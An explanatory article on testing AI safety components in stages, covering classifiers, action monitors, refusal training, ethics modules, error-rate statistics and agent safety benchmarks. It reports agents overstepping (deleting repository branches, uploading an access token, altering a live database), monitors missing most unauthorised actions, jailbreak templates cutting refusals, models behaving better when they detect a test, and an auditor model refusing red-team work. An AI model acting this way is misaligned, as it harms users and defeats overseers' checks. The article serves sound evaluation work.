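# Validating AI safety components in stages: simulation, sandboxing and independent audit

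## What a safety component is and why it is tested in stages

A safety component is a part of an AI system designed to prevent, detect or limit harmful behaviour. A chatbot may have a filter that blocks requests for weapon-making instructions, and a care robot may have a module that stops it from giving a patient's medical data to a stranger. Before anyone relies on such a component, they need to know how often it fails and under what conditions. A common way to find out is to test it in stages. It is first tested in simulation, where a failure harms nobody, then connected to the real system inside a sandbox (an isolated, monitored environment), and then audited by people outside the organisation that built it.

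### Four kinds of component

The most familiar kind of safety component is a screening classifier, a program that scores each request to a language model, and often each reply, and blocks those that score as harmful. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods, places these filters at the system's input, where they check for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards). A tester can run a classifier without the model it protects, using only a set of requests and replies in which someone has marked the harmful ones.

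A monitor does similar work on actions instead of text. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", classifiers approve or block those actions in place of the user. Anthropic says it wants to catch mistakes like those the agent has already made, such as deleting remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting changes to a live database. The monitor now runs by default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Testers can score a monitor alone on recorded actions, but they also need to test it together with the agent, because a new version of the agent will make different mistakes and a blocked agent may try a different approach.

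Refusal behaviour cannot be removed from a model and tested on its own. The developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests, so refusals depend on the same numerical weights that produce the answers. A tester can compare the model before and after this training, but both tests are of a whole model. Much of the recent evidence on AI safety testing also concerns complete models, so it provides only limited evidence about any single part.

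The ethics module has the longest history of the four. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces it to Arkin's "ethical governor" and the "consequence engine" of Winfield and colleagues. The governor suppresses or alters an autonomous weapon's lethal output to keep it within the laws of war. The consequence engine simulates the outcome of each candidate action and filters the actions through a safety and ethics logic. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the idea to a robot arm. Some modules also order new actions. The one in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) overrides the robot's planned tasks and orders a different one, such as calling a nurse. A module of this type is easy to test alone because it takes conditions as input and outputs an action.

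### The narrower legal term

European Union law gives the term "safety component" a different meaning. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, defines it in Article 3(14), and an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 rewrote that definition. Under the current text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, meaning it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It is also one if its failure or malfunction may endanger people's health and safety or property.

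The legal definition covers only certain kinds of harm. An engineer would call a classifier that blocks racist abuse or a module that protects a patient's privacy a safety component, but neither obviously guards against the risks named in the legal text. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its preamble that the old wording threatened to pull too many systems into the Act's high-risk class. It leaves the provider to determine the intended purpose, and adds that an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or non-safety user assistance, though Article 6(1b) brings a system back in if its failure would endanger health and safety.

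The same preamble's passage on AI-generated intimate imagery calls refusal training, content classification and runtime guardrails "technical measures and other safeguards". A developer could therefore run several safety components in the ordinary sense but none in the legal sense. The legal definition is wider in one respect, because it includes a component with no protective function, such as a steering controller, if its failure could injure someone.

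The "safety component" label helps determine whether the duties for high-risk systems apply. For AI embedded as a safety component in products under EU sectoral safety law, those duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's summary. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives the same date for the new provisions of Article 6.

### Validation, verification and two kinds of error

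Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a component meets its written specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what people need in its intended use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) summarizes this as the difference between building the system correctly and building the right system.

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes through exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. Each rule has a default and, usually, exceptions. For example, if the patient is not exercising, the robot's default is to show the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead, or asks what they want if it has already encouraged them. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts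 a nurse. To check the module that applies these rules, the team generated 750 cases with random conditions and worked out from the rules what the robot should do in each. They fed the conditions directly to the module, bypassing the robot's perception, and it gave the expected result in every case.

For verification, that is about as good as a test result gets, but the expected answers came from the rules themselves, so a bad rule would also have passed. For validation, the team interviewed four academic experts and changed the rules in response. One expert questioned an exception in the rule for starting a session. The revised exception covered a patient who wants the door shut for privacy when the room is too warm, and it required the robot to ask first. The same expert helped to add a rule for patients who complain of tiredness. Random test cases would not have shown that this rule was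 missing, however many the team ran. Still, four interviews are limited evidence. The team picked the experts by convenience, all of them had published on this type of rule, and no nurse or patient took part.

Others have tried both verification and validation on ethics modules. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes how Dennis and colleagues rebuilt a consequence engine so that they could verify it with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations. For validation, it cites the "ethical Turing test" of Anderson and colleagues, which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's.

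Verification and validation are harder to separate for a machine-learned classifier, because nobody can write a full specification of "harmful request". The National Academies point out that the data serve as the specification, which is always incomplete. Mathematical proofs of robustness exist, but they cover narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large networks, so even verification has to rely on testing.

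What such tests count is errors of two kinds. A miss is a harmful case that the component lets through, and a false alarm is a legitimate case that it wrongly blocks or flags. Each rate has its own denominator:

- miss rate = misses ÷ all harmful cases
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all legitimate cases

Reducing a monitor's false alarms tends to increase its misses, and vice versa. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's figures for its action monitor, reports that the monitor's first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions from real use, and that the full pipeline cut this to 0.4%. But the miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The full pipeline also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, or about nine cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 30%.

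Another test of the same monitor, which deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, produced a much worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the monitor missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and stopped 22 of 111 legitimate ones (19.8%). Both accounts are secondhand, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The two results need not conflict, because Anthropic's 17% came from mistakes that had occurred in use and the 81% came from cases built to be ambiguous. A prospective user can learn very little from a component's error rate without knowing which cases it was tested on.

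### Two meanings of "sandbox"

A technical sandbox is an isolated, monitored environment where a system can run without reaching live systems. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a product for a limited time. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a regulatory sandbox as a small-scale trial in the real world, under relaxed rules but with safeguards. The law firm DLA Piper gives 2 August 2027 as the date for national AI regulatory sandboxes under the amended EU timetable.

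*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets "validation" in Article 57(5) of the Act as allowing technical stress tests inside a supervised regulatory sandbox. But Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that a regulatory sandbox produces approvals, plans and reports, and that it is a mistake to treat participation as technical validation.

### What each stage adds

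Singh and colleagues treat a technical sandbox as a bounded experiment with monitors and records. They also explain why the experiments should come in a sequence. Any test holds part of the world fixed, and so assumes that this part does not matter. Each later stage drops one such assumption, which exposes something or someone to a new risk.

| Stage | Assumption it drops | Evidence it yields | Risk it adds |
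|---|---|---|---|
| Offline benchmark | None yet: inputs and scoring stay fixed | Estimates of error | Little, but feedback goes untested |
| Pure simulation | That the system's actions do not affect what it meets next | A record of how situations unfold | Errors in the model of the world |
| Deployed software in a modelled environment | That the real software behaves like its stand-in | Integration faults | Leaks into live networks |
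| Real devices or interfaces | That hardware behaves as modelled | Timing and responses to faults | Physical damage |
| Supervised field trial | That test conditions match real ones | Records of interventions and incidents | Direct harm and loss of privacy |

Monitoring after release then drops the assumption that conditions of use stay as they were.

Singh and colleagues designed this sequence for physical AI, such as robots and vehicles. The hardware stage is largely unnecessary for a monitor of a software agent, but the other stages still apply. Testers would first run the monitor on a list of recorded actions, then on a simulated agent that reacts to being blocked. Next, they would connect it to the real agent in an isolated copy of the agent's environment, and only then let a few users rely on it.

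Precautions have to increase as the tests become more realistic. A delayed command that corrupts a simulated state in one stage can move a powered arm in the next, so Singh and colleagues want a tested physical stop that works independently of the learned controller. They also ask that each hand-off between stages include a statement of the new assumption under test and the controls that limit the consequences.

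Even a careful field trial under real conditions can miss faults or leave them unexplained. Some software faults depend on which of two processes finishes first, and if nobody logged the order, a field trial cannot recover it afterwards. Dangerous situations are also rare, and a few weeks of live use may contain none. The National Academies observe that engineers often need simulated data because such situations are hard to collect in reality. However, simulated conditions differ from real ones, and simulation cannot establish how fast a physical relay responds. Singh and colleagues cap a deployment claim at its weakest necessary piece of evidence, so a good field trial cannot make up for a missing simulation.

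The 750 simulated cases for the care robot drew on all nine rules. The demonstration on a real humanoid used only one, and it did not test that rule's one-minute pause because the prototype did not yet implement time limits. The demonstration showed very little beyond the module's ability to drive a real machine, which the simulated cases could not show.

Early stages also stay in use after later ones begin. Qi and colleagues recommend replaying a collection of known failures every time someone changes the model, its memory policy or its tools. They suggest drawing some of these failures from shadow mode, in which a system runs on live inputs but its decisions have no effect.

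### A common pattern, not a standard

Testing in simulation, then in a sandbox, then through an outside audit is a sensible order, but no single standard prescribes it. Qi and colleagues set out seven stages, from offline replay of known failures through simulation, sandboxed execution and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) to monitoring in production. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has six, including a replay on a "digital twin", a virtual copy linked to the physical system, before shadow mode. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents laboratory testbeds, digital twins and pilot deployments as methods for different contexts, not as successive stages. None of the three includes an outside audit as a separate stage.

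An audit can also come before the final stage. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes a certification scheme for software modules in which human auditors inspect the code and its dependencies before anyone runs the module in a sandbox. This order is useful because someone reading the code may find malicious logic that would stay dormant throughout a test run. Outsiders could also review the simulated cases before the developer uses them, or watch the sandbox tests as they happen.

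An audit may also never happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which promises outside stress-testing of safeguards if the developer deems it warranted for a deployment and high-quality testing is available. The reviewers concluded that this step "appears optional".

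## Setting the claim and the pass mark before testing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also quotes a developer's plan for monitors that catch harmful behaviour "with a high recall rate". Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches. The quoted passage also proposes agreements on how soon monitors should analyse an agent's actions after the event, but it gives no figure for either recall or timing. If a monitor caught 80% of harmful actions within a day, nobody could tell from this passage whether it had passed.

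Before they start, testers need a claim to test and a pass mark for each gate. The claim is the statement that the tests are supposed to support, with its conditions and limits. A gate is the decision point at which a component either moves on to the next stage or goes back to its developers.

### From a vague aim to a testable claim

The claim "blocks harmful requests" is too vague to test. The table below gives a testable version for a hypothetical classifier that screens a public chatbot.

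| Part of the claim | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Help with growing or spreading a dangerous pathogen | A good score on insults or spam would prove nothing about pathogens |
| Users and attackers | The public, including people without laboratory training who spend up to two weeks trying to get past the safeguards | Experts with more time would find more gaps |
| Surrounding system | The public chat product, with refusal training and account bans active | Business customers may get the same model with other safeguards |
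| Error rates | Misses at most 5% of harmful requests and blocks at most 0.1% of legitimate ones | A classifier that blocks everything misses nothing |
| Delay | A decision within half a second, before the user sees a reply | A late decision cannot withdraw what the user has read |

The description of the attacker needs the most care, because a safeguard that stops an amateur may not slow down a professional. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), for instance, assumes a novice with less than $30,000. The acceptable delay before an alert depends on how fast the harm happens. An alert that arrives an hour after a live database is deleted is useless, but one about a months-long weapons project could arrive a day late and still help.

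The surrounding system matters because developers usually rely on several safeguards at once, and their miss rates can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of harmful requests and the model's refusal training misses 10%. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. But a disguise that gets a request past one may well get it past the other. Without assuming independence, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, puts the share that gets past both between zero and the smaller of the two miss rates, here 5%. A developer without evidence of independence can therefore claim only the 5% upper limit, which is ten times the 0.5% figure. To measure what a single safeguard contributes, *R-BED* compares results with it on and off in otherwise identical tests.

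### The AI Security Institute's five principles

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in February 2025. The paper sets out a procedure for moving from a requirement to a decision. Its five principles cover misuse safeguards, the measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. For each principle, the Institute asks the developer for a particular document.

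The developer begins by stating the requirements for the safeguards. A usage policy may say that users must not carry out cyber attacks with the model. The Institute would rewrite this as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. This small change is useful because a user can break a policy without anyone concluding that the safeguards failed. The Institute also recommends stating which attackers the requirements cover and any assumptions.

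The next step is a safeguards plan, which describes every safeguard in the deployed system. System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep people who would misuse the model from reaching it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working over time. The plan does not cover protection against theft of the model, and the developer may withhold commercially sensitive details from some parties.

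Under the third principle, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Red-teaming may target all the safeguards together or individual components, so the principles can also be used to test one component alone. The Institute wants third parties either to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.

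The fourth document is a plan for regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that worked at release. Finally, the developer writes a justification, using the evidence and the reassessment plan to argue that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The AI Security Institute would like outsiders to see and criticise this justification, and suggests publishing a redacted version. A template released with the Institute's full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, lists questions for developers to work through.

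The AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it expected to update the principles. In late November 2026, the research list on its site still showed only the original edition.

The Institute's summary sets no pass marks, and the developer decides what is sufficient only at the end, when it already knows the results. A developer that started with a vague requirement could follow all five principles and then declare whatever it had found sufficient. The pass marks therefore belong in the first document. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, criticises the lack of an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that developers use shared benchmarks, publish false alarm rates on harmless prompts, and report separately on each major way they offer the model.

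### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a classifier faces *n* harmful requests and stops them all. Its true miss rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the requests are independent of one another, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and use it as a 95% upper bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

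The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. *R-BED* calculates that it takes 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials to bring the bound below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives three billion clean runs for a failure rate of one in a billion.

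The care robot's ethics module made no errors in 750 simulated cases, which gives an upper bound of 0.4% on its error rate in cases generated the same way.

For a miss rate, *n* counts only harmful cases. Legitimate requests are plentiful, so a developer can easily measure false alarms on tens of thousands of them. But somebody has to write or collect the harmful ones, and producing 30,000 realistic requests for help with a pathogen would take a great deal of work.

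A single miss raises the number of trials needed for the bound of 1 in 10,000 from 30,000 to about 47,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying machine-learned control policies, warns that the number of trials rises rapidly as the observed failure rate nears the pass mark. With a pass mark of 5%, a classifier that misses nothing can pass after 59 harmful requests. One that misses 4% would need more than 1,300, even though it also meets the pass mark. Developers who want to run fewer trials should therefore build a component that beats its pass mark comfortably.

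Anthropic's *forecasting rare behaviors* points out that an evaluation may cover thousands of cases while a deployed model may process billions of queries a day, so a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing may work on the millionth attempt. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) find in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that tight estimates of very rare failures need prohibitively many model runs. Proof can sometimes replace part of the testing. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, if a proof covers all but 1% of the inputs a program will meet, testers need only a hundredth as many runs. Such a proof could help with an ethics module built from explicit rules, but much less with a learned classifier.

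Claims of improvement need their own calculation. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks whether a clean result on 520 harmful prompts, meaning no harmful replies, supports a developer's claim to have halved the rate of such replies. If the old rate was 1 in 100, it does, because a clean result is about 14 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. If the old rate was 1 in 1,000, a clean result is only about 1.3 times as likely, which is very weak evidence. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

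### Why attackers break the calculation

The 3/*n* bound assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions the component will meet in use. Testers can violate this assumption by accident. If they write 50 requests and have a program reword each one 600 times, they get 30,000 prompts that may carry little more information than the original 50.

Attackers search for a request that works, send it again and perhaps post it online, so their requests are not a random sample. A classifier that stopped all 30,000 test requests could still miss every request from someone who has found a wording that the test lacked. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who interferes with a system only after it has passed.

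The claim about attackers is better stated in terms of effort. A developer might claim, for example, that ten skilled testers with the same access as the public spent 40 hours each without finding a method that worked on most of the harmful requests. The strength of this evidence depends on whether those testers would have beaten a poor safeguard. Kaur gives an illustrative case in which a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of high-risk systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If such a campaign fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. A test using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as far, if it had to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. But if a campaign had a 90% chance of succeeding against both kinds of system, its failure would leave the odds unchanged.

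One way to check whether a red team is capable enough is to have it attack a deliberately weakened copy of the component. If the team can't break the copy either, its failure to break the real component means little. Monitor evaluations have the same problem. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute published a case study of how the choice of attack policy can make them misleading.

### When nearly all alarms are false

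Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier exactly meets its pass marks, so it catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,905 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct (95 out of 10,095). The developer might not suspect this from the test results. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 legitimate requests, the same classifier would raise 950 correct alarms and one false one, so 99.9% of its alarms would be correct. The error rates are the same in both cases, but harmful requests are far rarer in use than in the test.

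The claim also has to state what happens after an alarm, because that determines how much the false alarms matter. If an alarm blocks one reply and the user can rephrase, wrongly blocking one legitimate request in 1,000 may be acceptable. If a person has to review every alarm for five minutes, the 10,095 alarms take more than 800 hours of work. If an alarm closes an account or triggers a report to the police, a classifier whose alarms are false 99 times in 100 is unfit for the job.

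The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000 for half of the alarms to be right. The developer would need to test more than 300,000 legitimate requests with no false alarms to show that. Adding a second check on flagged requests is usually easier, but it will dismiss some real cases, as happened with Anthropic's two-stage action monitor.

The 100 harmful requests are also an assumption. Kaur describes the real rates for the most serious categories, such as biological and nuclear weapons, as contested and "largely unmeasured". If 1,000 of the 10 million requests were harmful, almost 9% of the alarms would be correct. A developer can measure the miss rate and the false alarm rate before release, but can only guess what share of alarms will be correct until the component runs on real traffic.

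### Fixing the rules before the results

Testers make many small decisions that affect the result. They choose the score above which the classifier blocks a request, decide whether a partly useful answer to a harmful question counts as a miss, and throw out test cases that seem badly written. Each choice may be defensible, but people who have already seen the results tend to prefer the ones that lead to a pass. Suppose a component deserves to fail but has a 5% chance of passing by luck under any one scoring rule. If testers try ten rules and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gives a pass is about 40%. Real scoring rules overlap, so the figure is lower in practice, but trying more of them still raises the chance of a false pass.

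*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) is a small example of setting the pass mark properly. The researchers wanted to know how often their evaluation method would wrongly register a signal in a control group, and they set a tolerance of 20% in advance. They found no false signals in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9%, so the method passed. The same data would have failed a 10% tolerance, which requires at least 29 trials with no false signals. A finer count gave 0 out of 54 and an upper bound of 5.4%, but the researchers reported it only as a description and based the decision on the cruder count. If they had been free to choose between the counts afterwards, they could have claimed the 5.4% figure without doing any more testing.

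The confidence level needs fixing too. At 97.5% instead of 95%, the bound for 0 out of 20 rises from 13.9% to 16.8%.

The stopping point also needs to be set before testing. If testers check the results every day and stop as soon as the bound falls below the pass mark, the 95% confidence level no longer holds, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. They can instead commit to a number of trials in advance or use a bound designed for repeated checks. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, such a bound is somewhat wider but does not change how the number of trials scales. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies one to the chance of encountering a type of failure not yet seen.

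It also helps to decide who bears the burden of proof. A cautious tester assumes that the miss rate exceeds the pass mark until the data rule this out. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, similarly treat the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability as a one-sided test against a set threshold. If the budget runs out before the data settle the question, Singh records the outcome as unresolved, and this should count as a reason to hold the component back at the gate.

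Kaur compares AI testing today with medicine before thalidomide, the drug whose harms helped bring in pre-registered trials with enough participants to detect a problem. AI developers can register their plans in the same way, as OpenAI has done with forecasts of how a new model will behave. Testers will sometimes find that a scoring rule was a mistake. They can change it if they record the change and rerun the test on fresh cases.

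### Whose judgment an ethics module should match

Everything so far has assumed that testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one. They mostly can for a pathogen classifier, despite some borderline requests, but sensible people may disagree about which answers from an ethics module are right. Zhou and Chen (2025) report in *E-LENS* that no single ethical principle has the explicit support of all published AI ethics guidelines, and they ask whom an AI system is supposed to be good for. They propose using users' stated requirements as the standard and having ethics experts or regulators check the evidence.

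That makes the claim testable, but the result can depend on who counts as the "user". Zhou and Chen apply their method to a system that shortlists job applicants. The employer uses such a system and the applicants are affected by its decisions, and the two may want different things from it. A developer who claims the system is fair should say which of them set the requirements.

A developer can also use written rules as the standard, as De Sanctis and colleagues did with nine rules for the care robot. The expected answer is then clear wherever the rules apply, but the developer can claim only that the component follows those rules.

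The alternative is to compare the module with the judgment of a panel. The developer then has to decide beforehand what to do when the panel splits. For example, five nurses might judge 100 situations, agreeing on 80 and splitting three to two on the other 20. Suppose the module matches them in 78 of the unanimous cases and sides with the majority in 10 of the split ones. If every case counts, it scores 88%. If only the unanimous cases count, it scores 97.5%. Both methods are defensible, but with a pass mark of 95%, the module passes only under the second.

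In *EEFA*, Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026) try to reduce such disagreement with a detailed scoring guide for AI agents. Raters give 0, 1 or 2 points on criteria such as whether the agent asks for confirmation before it deletes a file. These points feed into five scores out of ten, for human control, avoiding harm, honesty, privacy and accountability. When the guide is used on existing benchmarks, two trained raters should score a sample independently and reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so raters who would agree half the time by luck need to agree at least 85% of the time. Pallikala and Hariprasad say that the guide needs revision if raters cannot apply it consistently or it fails to separate known good cases from bad ones. They have not yet tried it on real agents.

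High agreement would show that the raters read the guide in the same way, but the guide could still be wrong, since two people trained on the same mistaken standard will also agree. The weights are ethical judgments too. Privacy counts for 15% of the total, so an agent with a zero for privacy and full marks for everything else would score 8.5 out of 10. A hospital that regards privacy as essential would have to set a separate minimum score for it before scoring starts.

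## Simulation with constructed cases

Once testers have a claim, a pass mark and an agreed standard for right answers, they start by making up cases to run. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks (published sets of test cases) for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a command line. Only one of the 40 lets the agent act on live systems. These benchmarks score whole agents, so to isolate the effect of a single component, testers need to compare results with it on and off, as *R-BED* does.

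Constructed cases range from a bare list of requests to a simulated house with a robot in it. More realistic cases usually take more work, and each method leaves out something different.

### Labelled test sets

A labelled test set is a list of inputs for which someone has already decided the right answer. For a screening classifier the inputs are requests, and for a monitor they are records of what an agent did. R-Judge, one of the sets that Li and colleagues describe, holds 569 such records from 27 risk scenarios and tests whether a model recognises the risks in them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 74.4% of the time, and most other models did little better than chance. Newer models may do better, but the format still suits a monitor, since a monitor's only function is to read such records and flag some of them.

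Constructed cases work less well for testing refusal training, because a model can recognise a danger and still go ahead. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) compared how models answered direct questions about risky actions with how they behaved when the same risks came up during a task. The models often showed good awareness of the risks when asked, but then failed to act on it.

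The inputs in a test set also don't change when the monitor blocks one, so a monitor that would stop every first attempt but miss every retry still gets a perfect score.

A component that blocks everything also gets a perfect score on a set with only harmful cases. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety, not whether the agent still does useful work. A test set for a classifier also needs legitimate requests, especially ones that resemble harmful requests, such as a pharmacist's question about a fatal dose. The set needs replacing from time to time because, as Anthropic warns, published evaluations can end up in later models' training data.

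### Variants of known cases

An easy way to get more test cases is to alter existing ones. A program or a language model changes the wording, language or tools of a known harmful request, or wraps the request in a jailbreak. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, expands 110 tasks to 440 this way, and RAS-Eval, which tests agents against attacks, expands 80 cases to 3,802.

Variants of a test case can produce very different results. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about half of AgentHarm's tasks as written and 73% with a standard jailbreak template added. Its refusal rate fell from 49% to 14%.

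Testers can also score whether the component gives the same verdict on requests that mean the same thing. None of the 40 benchmarks is designed mainly to measure this. Li and colleagues recommend at least five paraphrases of each case.

A classifier's miss rate depends on whether it is counted by variant or by case. Suppose a classifier is tested on 3,802 variants of 80 cases and misses one variant in each of 40 cases. It has missed about 1% of the variants, but half of the cases have a wording that gets past it. The second figure is more relevant for attackers who can keep trying. Neither figure measures how well the classifier handles kinds of request outside the 80 cases. For example, variants of a phishing email don't test whether it catches a request about poisoning a water supply.

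### Simulated users

Some failures appear only after several turns. A user may build up to a harmful request through ten innocent ones, and a filter that checks each message separately may pass them all. Developers test for this at scale by having one language model play the user.

The best-known tool of this kind is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A tester writes a "seed", a short instruction about what to probe. An auditor model turns it into a scenario and plays the users and tools in a conversation with the model under test. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another. One or more judge models then score the transcript for behaviours such as deception or cooperation with misuse. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses Petri for its experiments and limits the auditor to 30 turns.

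Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger run, in which two auditor models each worked through 181 seeds with every model under test. This produced 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores. The tests covered whole models, but a developer could test a filter the same way by placing it between the auditor and the model and checking at which turn it intervenes.

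Petri's scores work better for comparing systems than for estimating failure rates. Anthropic says the absolute values depend on how many seeds could plausibly draw out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. A developer therefore can't use a Petri score to show that a component misses at most 5% of harmful requests from the public.

The auditor also has to act convincingly, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. As a side effect, the temptations came later in the conversation, surrounded by mundane material, and several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some models had missed or ignored the temptation. A transcript without misbehaviour can therefore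 mean that the model declined to misbehave or that it never noticed the chance, and testers should check which before they count it as a pass.

Even with such fixes, wholly invented scenarios look less real than conversations that continue a recorded session, according to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). Petri's third version has an optional add-on that runs the test with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

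The auditor's limits can also distort the results. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what an auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background material it receives. A safety-trained auditor may also be least willing to run the most important tests. In the tests of compliance with harmful requests, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 refused to play the auditor so often that two of the three set-ups produced no results for it.

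### Tools imitated by a language model

An agent's worst mistakes involve tools, and connecting a test agent to a real bank or hospital is dangerous. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, uses a language model to imitate the tools instead. When the agent requests a bank transfer, GPT-4 writes the reply that the bank's software might give.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the instructions in ToolEmu are harmless but incomplete. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a bill without saying which account to use. ToolEmu tests whether the agent guesses, and whether the guess could do damage. The simulated tools include bank accounts, patient records, a smart lock and traffic control. ToolEmu has 144 cases, 36 toolkits containing 311 tools, and nine types of risk. Another language model scores the outcome. Li and colleagues estimate that testing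 takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time.

Since both the tool replies and the verdicts came from language models, the team had people check the failures, and they judged 68.8% to be real-world risks. Li and colleagues call the remaining 31.2% a "false positive rate", which is misleading because it is a share of the flagged runs, whereas a false positive rate is a share of all the safe runs. If ToolEmu flagged 100 runs out of 1,000, people confirmed 69, and the other 900 were all safe, the false positive rate would be 31 out of 931, or 3.3%. The human check also doesn't show how many real failures went unflagged, because it covered only flagged runs.

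When a language model imitates the tools an agent uses, tests miss faults that depend on how real software behaves. If the agent asks to delete some files, the model writes a plausible reply, such as that the files are gone. Real software may delete half of them before hitting a permission error, and the agent then has to handle the partial deletion.

ToolEmu was still used for research in 2025, but newer benchmarks mostly run actual code. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, ToolEmu is the only one that relies on a language model to imitate tools. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases in 349 interactive environments, and none of the 16 agents tested scored above 60% for safety. OpenAgentSafety runs 356 tasks with a real command line, browser and messaging system inside isolated containers. *AgentCanary* (2026) adds local web and mail servers, along with working substitutes for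 outside services. It is designed to expose partly completed tasks, poor recovery from errors and behaviour that depends on earlier steps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a new use for imitation, in replaying recorded coding sessions.

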